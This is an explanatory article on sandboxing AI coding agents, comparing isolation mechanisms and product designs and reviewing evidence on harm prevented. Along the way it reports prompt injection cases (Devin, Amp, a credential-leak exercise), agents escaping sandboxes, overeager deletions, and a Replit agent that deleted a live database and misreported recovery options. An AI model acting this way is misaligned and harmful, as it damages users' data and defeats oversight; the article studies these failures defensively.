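# Sandboxing AI agents: how much harm execution isolation prevents and what it costs

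## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what is it meant to contain?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and other processes a program can reach, using software the program doesn't control. Web browsers have long run web pages' scripts in sandboxes because nobody can vouch for every script. Developers now also sandbox AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run shell commands, edit files and call online services, often on the user's own machine and often with nobody checking each step. Without a sandbox, a wrong command does the same damage whether the agent or the user runs it.

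The definition includes the words "outside that program's control" to distinguish a sandbox from an instruction. If the agent's instructions tell it to stay out of a folder, the model may still open it, whereas a sandbox makes the folder unreachable.

### One task through the agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model only takes in and produces text, so an ordinary program called the harness runs commands for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's request, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running the test suite. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.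 Once the prompt includes the error message, the model's next calls might open a source file, then edit it, then rerun the tests. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds.

The sandbox takes effect when the harness starts the command. Until then, a bad decision by the model is only text. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, call this point the agent-execution boundary, where "internal decisions become real actions". Without a sandbox, the test suite runs as an ordinary process with all the developer's rights. The harness can instead launch it in a sandbox that lets it write to the project folder, for example, but not read the developer's other files or open a network connection. The operating system or a virtual machine refuses anything beyond those limits, the refusal goes back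 to the model as output, and the loop continues.

The model is usually not in the sandbox, and the harness need not be either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains how the harness was moved out of the sandbox in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The first version ran the harness's whole loop inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. The engineers then moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic rates the loss of security as minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

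A sandbox also covers only the tool calls that pass through it, so an agent described as sandboxed often runs only some of its actions inside the sandbox. Codex, as Bolin notes, applies its sandbox to its own shell tool, while tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeager initiative, prompt injection, or a model with a goal of its own. Misuse by the user is a fifth reason.

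An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a 2026 case in which an agent was rebuilding a test environment for stock-options analysis software. The environment contained junctions, or pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. It also wrecked the project's version history, so the developer could not use it to recover them.

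An overeager agent understands the goal well enough but does more than the user authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, and one was an old backup holding the only copy of the credentials for a production database. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. The task still counted as done because the trash was gone too, which makes this kind of failure hard to spot.

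Overeager actions are also common, at least in tests. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found them in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, depending on the pairing of agent and model. The range was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, whose harness pauses for confirmation before continuing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, reports a rate of 19.51% across 10,000 harmless requests, but its method steers runs towards the scenarios that trigger the behaviour most often. Every scenario in both benchmarks contains a trap, so neither benchmark measures the rate in ordinary work.

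Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real products, most of them prompt injections. One attack, on the coding agent Devin, relied only on normal uses of things the agent already had. Text on a web page directed Devin to start a web server over its entire file system, open that server to the internet with a tool Devin's makers had supplied for testing, and send the attacker the address.

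Clear examples of a model pursuing a goal of its own are harder to find. When Anthropic launched auto mode in 2026, it wrote that it tests every model for this but did not see it in practice. The nearest public case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its guardrails switched off. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the model broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. Headlines called the model rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Woodward seems right about the goal, which came from the test. On that reading,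 this was overeager behaviour carried out with far more skill.

Users can misuse an agent maliciously or carelessly, for example by telling it to skip a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they do not understand. Anthropic describes an internal exercise that falls between carelessness and prompt injection. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. The prompt listed routine setup steps, including one that told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 trials. A safeguard that checks actions against the user's wishes would not flag this, because the user did enter the instruction. Blocking outgoing traffic or access to the credentials file would have prevented the leak.

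The main attraction of a sandbox is that its designer does not have to work out which of the five causes is at work. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agent code on Linux, assumes that the confined process may execute code an attacker has influenced or take in data an attacker controls. The tool denies access to the rest of the user's home directory by default. Network access is harder to restrict, because the same process has legitimate reasons to contact model providers, package registries and documentation sites.

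### How likely a failure is, and how much damage it can do

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the probability of a failure and the damage a failure could do. As a rough formula,

expected harm per task = *p* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent takes a harmful action during the task and *D* is the average damage when it does. The blast radius is the upper limit on *D*: the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. It depends on that access and not on how well the model behaves. An agent that can read a database has a smaller blast radius than the same agent with permission to write to it.

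Training, clearer instructions and classifiers (smaller models that judge each action before it runs) all reduce *p* fairly well. Claude Code's overeager rate on the matched scenarios was 0% when Qu and colleagues spelled out in the prompt what the agent was allowed to touch, and 17.1% when they removed that text. Anthropic's classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions. On a benchmark of prompt injections, single attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who had 100 tries and could adapt succeeded 5–6% of the time. None of these measures changes *D*, so an overeager action that the classifier misses can still delete the production database.

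A sandbox mainly changes *D*. In a hypothetical example, one task in a thousand goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $1,000,000 on a machine that holds production credentials. The expected loss is $1,000 per task, or about $167 with a classifier that stops five failures in six. If the agent instead works on a disposable copy with no credentials, where a failure costs $2,000 in lost work, the expected loss is $2 per task without the classifier and about 33 cents with it. The size of this reduction depends entirely on what is kept out of the sandbox, and most of it would be lost if the production credentials were inside.

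The effect on *p* is smaller and could go either way. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a sandbox also simplifies the agent's surroundings by removing irrelevant files and dangerous options, which should mean fewer mistakes. But people watch a sandboxed agent less closely, and being able to do so is part of why they wanted the sandbox.

According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, but the potential damage keeps growing because companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year before it published its account.

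### Permission prompts, monitors and test environments

A sandbox lets an AI agent's actions run but limits what they can reach. People use the term loosely and confuse sandboxes with other safeguards, such as permission prompts. With a permission prompt, a person decides whether an action runs. Once approved, the action runs with whatever rights the agent has, and Claude Code's users approve about 93% of the time.

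A monitor logs an agent's tool calls, raises alarms and helps people reconstruct an incident afterwards, so Zhou and colleagues treat observability as a separate part of the harness. Logging the deletion of a database does not restore it. A sandbox can also interfere with monitoring. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine.

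"Sandbox" also has an older meaning, a place to try things out. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) groups confinement with running generated code to test whether it behaves securely. The same category includes a set-up in which one language model simulates the computer and another grades the agent's safety. Such a simulation helps people learn how an agent behaves, but it provides no protection once the agent moves to real work. A test environment that executes real commands on a real network also needs a boundary, as OpenAI learned in July.

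### Confinement and least privilege

The ideas behind sandboxing are about fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing on to its owner. He wanted a solution to this confinement problem for "an arbitrary program", which meant imposing the constraint while the program runs, whatever its code contains. Forbidding all contact with other programs would work, but he thought it impractical. He then listed the remaining ways data could leak: storage that another program can read later, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as deliberate variations in the program's load on the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), were also concerned with errors. Their principle of least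 privilege holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident. They also advised refusing access by default and listing what is permitted, as a modern allowlist does. An agent's sandbox has to provide both confinement, which failed when Devin's file system was exposed, and least privilege, which failed when the 48,000 files were deleted.

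### When the program writes its own commands

Lampson's approach carries over to agents fairly well because it doesn't depend on knowing what the program will do. Least privilege is harder to apply. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an analyst can check the code against them. An agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, has no fixed program to analyse. The model in effect writes a new one for each request. If a user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, the least privilege is access to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. A person or a program has to work out the new limits, possibly when the prompt already contains text from strangers. Clearing the prompt first would be safer, but the agent would lose track of its work.

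Giving that job to the model is also a problem, because security engineers try to base a system's guarantees on a small set of parts that behave the same way every time, and a language model does not. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. Designers also can't tell the model to ignore every instruction it encounters while working, because the agent needs some of them, such as the manual for a new tool. In practice, sandboxes tend to use broad limits that don't require understanding the task. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, allows writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default.

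A program that writes its own commands can also edit the files that define its limits. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how a prompt injection got Amp to add malicious commands to that list, and those commands then ran on the developer's machine. Even without an attacker, Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to finish the task they had been given.

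## How does each kind of isolation work?

To use the disk or the network card, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has several hundred system calls, for jobs such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network address. When a program makes one, the processor pauses the program and switches to the kernel's code. That code checks whether the user's account has the necessary rights, does the job or returns an error, and then lets the program continue. A sandbox puts extra rules, or an extra kernel, between the program's request and the machine.

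Suppose the coding agent fixing a failing test needs sample data. It runs curl, a standard download program, to fetch a price list from a website and save it in the project folder as prices.json. Leaving out some details, curl makes one system call to create a socket (its end of a network connection), another to connect the socket to the website, and more to send the request and receive the reply. It then opens prices.json and writes the data. Without a sandbox, all of these calls succeed because curl runs with the developer's permissions. The same kinds of calls would also succeed if a prompt injection had caused the agent to upload the developer's private keys to an attacker's server.

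This kind of sandbox can fail in two ways. Its rules may permit a harmful call, or the kernel code that handles a permitted call may have a bug. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux bug that let an ordinary program take control of system memory. The program opened a particular file and ran several threads at once so that two operations collided. File and network rules don't help after that, because the attacker controls the kernel that enforces them.

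### Rules that the operating system applies to a process

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the command on the developer's own machine and kernel, but the kernel applies stricter rules to it. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex launches each command on a Mac through a program called sandbox-exec, with a profile of what the command may do. The kernel then checks the command's file and network operations against both the profile and the user's ordinary permissions. The profile also applies to any program the command starts.

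On Linux, agents get much the same effect from two tools, bubblewrap and seccomp. Bubblewrap starts the command in new namespaces, which give a process its own version of things the whole machine normally shares, such as the file tree or the network. It can make the project folder writable and the rest of the disk read-only, leave some folders out, and cut off outside network access. Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. It can block every attempt to create a certain type of socket, for example. But it can't allow access to prices.json while blocking access to a private key, because it checks only the call's number and raw arguments, not the file name they point to.

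Codex uses both tools by default. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to the control socket of Docker, a program for managing containers, effectively has access to the whole host.

In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, curl has no direct route to the website, so Claude Code sets environment variables that point curl to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it. If the website's name is on a list of permitted sites, the proxy passes the traffic along. Curl can then open prices.json to save the data because the project folder is writable. An attempt to save the data over the developer's shell startup file would have failed. On a Mac, curl uses the computer's real network, but the Seatbelt profile blocks every connection except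 the one to the proxy.

The sandboxed command still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a single kernel bug like Dirty Cow is enough to let it break out. gVisor's developers describe such a command as "only one system call away from host compromise". They are promoting an alternative, but Anthropic accepts the same point about its own sandbox. A tight seccomp filter would remove much of the risk, since a bug in a system call is harmless if the command can't make that call. This works well for a program with a narrow job, but a coding agent runs compilers, package managers and whatever the project's tests start. A filter that allows all of them to work leaves most of the kernel exposed.

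### Containers

Containers use the same kernel features as bubblewrap, plus control groups, which cap how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use. The main difference is that Claude Code and Codex start with the developer's own machine and use bubblewrap to restrict access, while a container starts with an image, which is a packaged file tree with its own copies of the system's programs. The container has none of the developer's files until someone mounts a folder into it.

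Inside a container, curl's system calls still go to the host's kernel. When curl opens prices.json, the kernel looks up the path in the container's own file tree, so curl writes the file to a temporary layer that is deleted with the container. If the developer has mounted the project folder with write access, curl writes the file to the developer's disk instead. Curl can normally reach the website through the container's virtual network card. In the strict setup that Anthropic recommends for companies, the container's only network access is through a Unix socket to a proxy on the host.

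A container improves on bubblewrap by keeping the developer's other files out, but it is hardly stronger against a kernel bug. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a security design for agents that manage servers. It recommends stronger isolation than a container for code the agent has written, because one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape a container. The design also tightens the container's settings. Processes run without administrator rights, the system files are read-only, and the container doesn't receive the access token that Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, would otherwise give it.

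### gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor puts a second kernel between the command and the real one. This second kernel, called the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary program with few rights. It is a fresh implementation of the Linux system calls in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and it never passes a call from the sandbox straight through to the host. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to catch the calls, but here seccomp redirects each call to the Sentry instead of just allowing or refusing it.

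The Sentry handles some calls without the host. When a program requests its own process number, the Sentry returns the number from a private table. Downloading the price list requires the host. When curl connects to the website, the Sentry's own network code builds the packets and sends them through a virtual network card, so the host's kernel receives packets but no connect call. When curl opens prices.json, a helper process with slightly more rights, the Gofer, opens the file on the host and gives the Sentry a handle to it. The Sentry then makes its own call to write the data.

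The Sentry makes that call, so curl can't choose its exact form. This matters because attacks like Dirty Cow depend on carefully chosen calls. Some settings loosen this isolation by letting the Sentry open files itself or use the host's network directly.

gVisor still shares the host's kernel, but only through a short list of permitted calls. To break out that way, an attacker needs one exploit against the Sentry and another against the host's kernel, and the two have no code in common. That is the developers' own claim about their product, though it follows from the design. A single flaw elsewhere can still defeat gVisor. A bug in the container software might start a container without gVisor, for instance. Or a flaw in the processor, such as Spectre, might leak data from other programs without any system call for gVisor to catch. The design also causes some compatibility problems, because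 a program can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. Code inside can affect the host only through a VM exit, in which the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. A conventional virtual machine imitates a whole PC, including its USB ports and firmware. A microVM omits most of that virtual hardware. The best-known tool for running microVMs is Firecracker. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built it on KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* explains that Firecracker supplies only a few simple virtual devices.

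All of curl's system calls go to the guest kernel, which handles them as any Linux kernel would. To send a packet, the guest kernel puts it in the queue of a virtual network card, and the Firecracker process on the host picks it up and sends it on. The guest kernel writes prices.json to a virtual disk, which is usually one large file on the host. Getting prices.json into the developer's real project folder takes a further step, such as copying it out. In a stricter version that Anthropic describes, the microVM has no network card and reaches a proxy on the host through a vsock, a direct channel between guest and host.

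An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel can take over the guest but is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code behind the virtual devices. gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but gVisor's documentation cautions that device code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the host process running it often has no sandbox of its own. Firecracker has few devices and comes with a program called the jailer. According to Northflank, a company that hosts sandboxes, the jailer confines the Firecracker process with namespaces, control groups and seccomp. An attacker who exploits a virtual device is therefore still in a second sandbox. A flaw in KVM would be more serious because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

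Both gVisor and microVMs make an attacker get past a second kernel, so choosing between them is harder than the order of this list suggests. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a tool for running agents' code on servers, lets operators pick either gVisor or Kata Containers, which wraps containers in lightweight virtual machines. Docker (2026) chose microVMs for its product that runs coding agents unsupervised on developers' own machines.

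### Egress proxies and allowlists

All four mechanisms can cut off the network or leave it open, but blocking an attacker's server while allowing other websites requires an egress proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because each protects the other. An agent with an open network can send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter system files to regain network access.

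An egress proxy works only if the sandbox has removed every other route out. In Claude Code, curl connects to the proxy and sends it the website's name. If the name isn't on the allowlist, the proxy either refuses the connection or holds it until a user or a classifier decides. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses the connection if the address is local. Without that second check, an attacker who controlled a permitted name could point it at the internal address where cloud servers fetch their own credentials. If both checks pass, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic.

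The proxy checks domain names because the addresses behind them change, which is why Podala Narasimha considers rules based only on addresses insufficient. But the name comes from the program inside the sandbox, and the proxy normally can't read the encrypted request that follows. With domain fronting, a malicious program can name a permitted site to the proxy and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different site served by the same hosting network. To detect this, the proxy has to decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt the traffic, which requires installing a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy as the website.

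Some harmless programs also fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and connect directly, so they fail even when the destination is on the list. In Codex, a user is more likely to open the network completely by mistake, because network access and the proxy are separate settings. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

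Even a correct allowlist can let an attack through. Anthropic suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that domain. It thought of its own allowlist as a filter on destinations until an attack went through a permitted domain.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a password or access token, for example to push code to GitHub. If the token is inside the sandbox, any code running there can copy it. Developers usually keep the token outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to the agent's requests.

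The web version of Claude Code does this for Git, the version control system. Git runs inside the sandbox and logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a credential made for that session. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether a push targets the branch set up for the task. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. According to Anthropic, GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers and never enter the session's virtual machine. An attacker inside the sandbox could steal only the session credential, which is short-lived and can't be used outside that session.

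Claude Code on a developer's own machine offers something similar, called masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy swaps in the real token on requests to chosen sites. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and the decryption feature is still experimental. Developers also have to list each credential they want to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

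On a company's servers, the narrower token can also carry the user's identity. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway exchanges the user's token for one with fewer rights that names both the user and the agent. The services behind the gateway then allow only what both the user and the agent may do, so a junior employee can't use a powerful agent to reach data that the employee isn't allowed to see.

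Codex's cloud version takes a blunter, two-phase approach. In the first phase, a setup script can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install private packages. In the second, the agent works, offline by default. Codex deletes the secrets before the second phase starts, so the agent can neither leak nor use them.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft, and a proxy that checks requests can also limit misuse. But an agent allowed to push to a branch can still push bad code to it.

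### Five designs from Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it isolates three products, each with a different mechanism. Two of the products have since changed or have defaults that a user might not expect.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, but Anthropic still has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers from reaching each other's data. Most of the work before launch therefore went into conventional security, such as network configuration and logins between internal services. The engineers concentrated on the parts they had built themselves, since gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

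Claude Code works on the developer's own files, so a remote container would be less useful. Its first version asked permission before every write, command or network connection. Users soon stopped reading the requests carefully, and Anthropic added the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* stated in December 2026 that this sandbox is off by default. Once the developer turns it on, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the network allowlist starts empty. Commands can still read most files on the machine, including private keys and saved cloud credentials, and they inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only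 inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Codex on a developer's machine uses similar mechanisms with a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox is on in the standard permissions mode, where it limits writing to the project and temporary folders and blocks network access. Codex also has its own sandbox for Windows.

Both companies make some files in the project folder read-only so that an agent can't edit its own limits, as Amp did. Codex protects its settings and the whole folder where Git keeps a project's history, so the agent has to leave the sandbox even to save a commit. Claude Code allows commits and blocks changes only to Git's configuration and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain moments. Claude Code's approach is more convenient, but Codex's would have protected better in the case of the 48,000 deleted files, where the agent also wrecked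 the version history.

Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. These containers can't access the user's machine, and a two-phase arrangement keeps secrets away from the agent.

Many of Claude Cowork's users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The design in the May account uses a virtual machine on the user's computer, running on the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. On the disk, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a session token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

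Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Cowork has to find where a link leads before checking whether access is allowed, because a link in a permitted folder can point outside it.

Cowork sessions now run by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Notebookcheck reported the change in July 2026. All traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours. Requests for files on the user's computer go through the desktop app, which gives access only to folders the user has connected.

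Existing desktop installations keep the local virtual machine. According to Anthropic, companies on the Enterprise plan also have to turn on cloud sessions themselves. Companies' security software couldn't monitor the local virtual machine from outside, but a beta test now lets them run that software inside it.

### The whole agent inside the boundary, or only its code

The designers of all these products had to decide whether to put the harness in the sandbox along with the commands it runs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside, under permission rules that Claude Code applies, so a sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the file-reading tool. Hooks also run outside, with all the user's rights, as do local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools).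 For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the built-in sandbox as insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the same sandbox.

Running the whole agent, including the harness, inside the sandbox also removes a weak point. A harness outside the sandbox can run commands without it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user might get it to do so. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from the sandbox.

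An agent needs some things that are risky to put in a sandbox. It has to contact the model provider, so the allowlist can't be empty. It also needs its own login. OpenAI warns that if someone runs Codex in a container with its inner sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. The agent also needs to write to its own settings folder. Unless the user blocks the sensitive parts of that folder, an agent could leave behind a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the program starts.

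Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of the local virtual machine because of startup failures. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. In cloud sessions, the harness is back inside the sandbox with the code. Startup failures are probably less of a problem there because Anthropic manages the servers. Tokens for connected services such as email stay outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's servers call those services for the agent.

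Podala Narasimha avoids the choice by using two boundaries. The agent runs in one container that can reach only the model provider, a name lookup service and a gateway to its tools. The code it writes runs in a separate sandbox, usually with no outside network and no credentials. Malicious code would have to escape its sandbox before it could steal the agent's login, and an agent hijacked by prompt injection could still act only through the gateway. The design seems sound for servers, although Podala Narasimha doesn't measure how well it stops attacks. Most developers may find two environments too much trouble to maintain on a laptop.

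Any of the four mechanisms can isolate either the whole agent or only the code it runs. They differ in how much they share with the host, and that largely determines where companies use them.

| Mechanism | Still shared with the host | Typical use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Operating system rules (Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp) | The whole kernel, and any files the rules leave readable | Everyday coding on a developer's own machine, as in Claude Code and local Codex |
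| Container | The whole kernel, and any mounted folders | A standard development environment for a team, or hosted coding, as in Codex's cloud version |
| gVisor | A short list of the host kernel's system calls, and any mounted folders | Servers that run code for many customers, as in claude.ai |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor, a few virtual devices and any shared folders | Unsupervised coding agents, as in Docker's product, and short-lived jobs for many customers |

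## How much damage does isolation prevent?

The most direct way to measure how much damage isolation prevents is to attack the same agent on the same tasks with and without a boundary, then compare the damage and the number of tasks it finishes. Few researchers have done this. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with harmful actions such as tool misuse and sandbox escape, while about two-thirds dealt with prompt injection and other ways to mislead the model. Some of the best-known evidence therefore comes from cases where no effective boundary existed.

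### Two failures without a boundary

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by describing them. He had declared a code freeze, so nothing in the live system should have changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it himself.

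According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the warnings were only text in a prompt, and he hadn't realised that the agent's development work and the live app shared a single database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem, and said that Replit was separating development databases from live ones.

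According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy, so the same mistake today should destroy only development data. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves them carelessly could still lose live data.

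The second failure occurred in an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. An employee was tricked into using a malicious prompt, and Claude leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of it. This result measures how often the agent fails when nothing stops it, so it doesn't show how well a boundary works. Because every run used the same prompt, 96% is the success rate of one well-made attack, and other attacks might succeed much less often.

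Anthropic's argument that a boundary would have prevented the leak seems right, but it isn't based on a measurement, and it depends on the boundary's settings. By default, Claude Code's sandbox would have let the agent read the file. It would have stopped the upload only if the employee, who already trusted the prompt, had not approved the connection.

### Separating apps from one another

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first controlled tests of isolation in *IsolateGPT*, using chat assistants that connect to third-party apps such as email and cloud drives. Normally one model sees the descriptions and data of every app, so text from one app can change how the model uses another. IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process with its own instance of the model. A central hub chooses the app for each request and passes messages between apps in fixed formats, usually after asking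 the user for permission. The permission dialog includes a warning if an app requests something the hub didn't predict the task would need.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on an otherwise similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks tried to make one app misuse another or to steal data from an app or the system's memory. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, and many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised the planted instructions. With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission dialog, and all of those dialogs carried a warning.

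The attack success rate with isolation therefore depends on the user, and could range from zero to 7.6%. Claude Code's users approve about 93% of its permission prompts. If IsolateGPT's users did the same, about 7% of attacks would succeed, and isolation would have prevented roughly two-thirds of the harm. People probably read warnings more carefully than routine prompts, but the experiment only counted dialogs and didn't measure how users answered them.

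Some of the protection doesn't depend on the user. In one demonstration, a malicious ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. This worked in the shared system but failed in IsolateGPT, where the instruction affected only the malicious app's own copy of the model. In another demonstration, which had no attacker, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the model passed the medical history to the travel app. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing personal data, and the user refused.

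In the original tests, the systems with and without isolation both correctly answered every query that needed one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those that needed apps to work together. Isolation added less than 30% to the time for about three-quarters of the queries. But queries that needed several independent apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, largely because each app's model had to make its own plan. Isolation multiplied the cost by 1.85 in a sample of the queries.

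GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *AgentSys* (2026) repeats the security test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and personal tasks with planted prompt injections. No attack succeeded against IsolateGPT, but isolation cut the share of harmless tasks completed by more than half, from 63.54% without any defence. *AgentSys* presents a competing design, and its test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The loss might be smaller with a current model. Still, the result casts doubt on the original claim that isolation doesn't reduce functionality. *AgentSys* attributes the loss to rigid execution paths, which may not have been a problem for the original test queries.

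### Checking a browser agent's web requests

It is hard to write rules for each click or keystroke of an agent that uses a web browser, because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that an agent forbidden to open a website directly could still reach it through a search engine. Their sandbox, a Chrome extension, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites rather than the agent's clicks and typing. It uses a published list to translate each request into an action, such as "add a login key". Before the agent starts, a language model chooses the smallest set of permissions that the user's task needs, and the user confirms them. The model sees only the user's request and the available permissions, so malicious text on a web page can't influence its choice.

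Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a site for hosting code, with two tasks: commenting on an issue and upvoting it. Without the sandbox, prompt injections from an existing benchmark, WASP, succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. Because attacks that the model ignores can't test a sandbox, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's steps directly. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, which tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and give the attacker access to the account, among other things.

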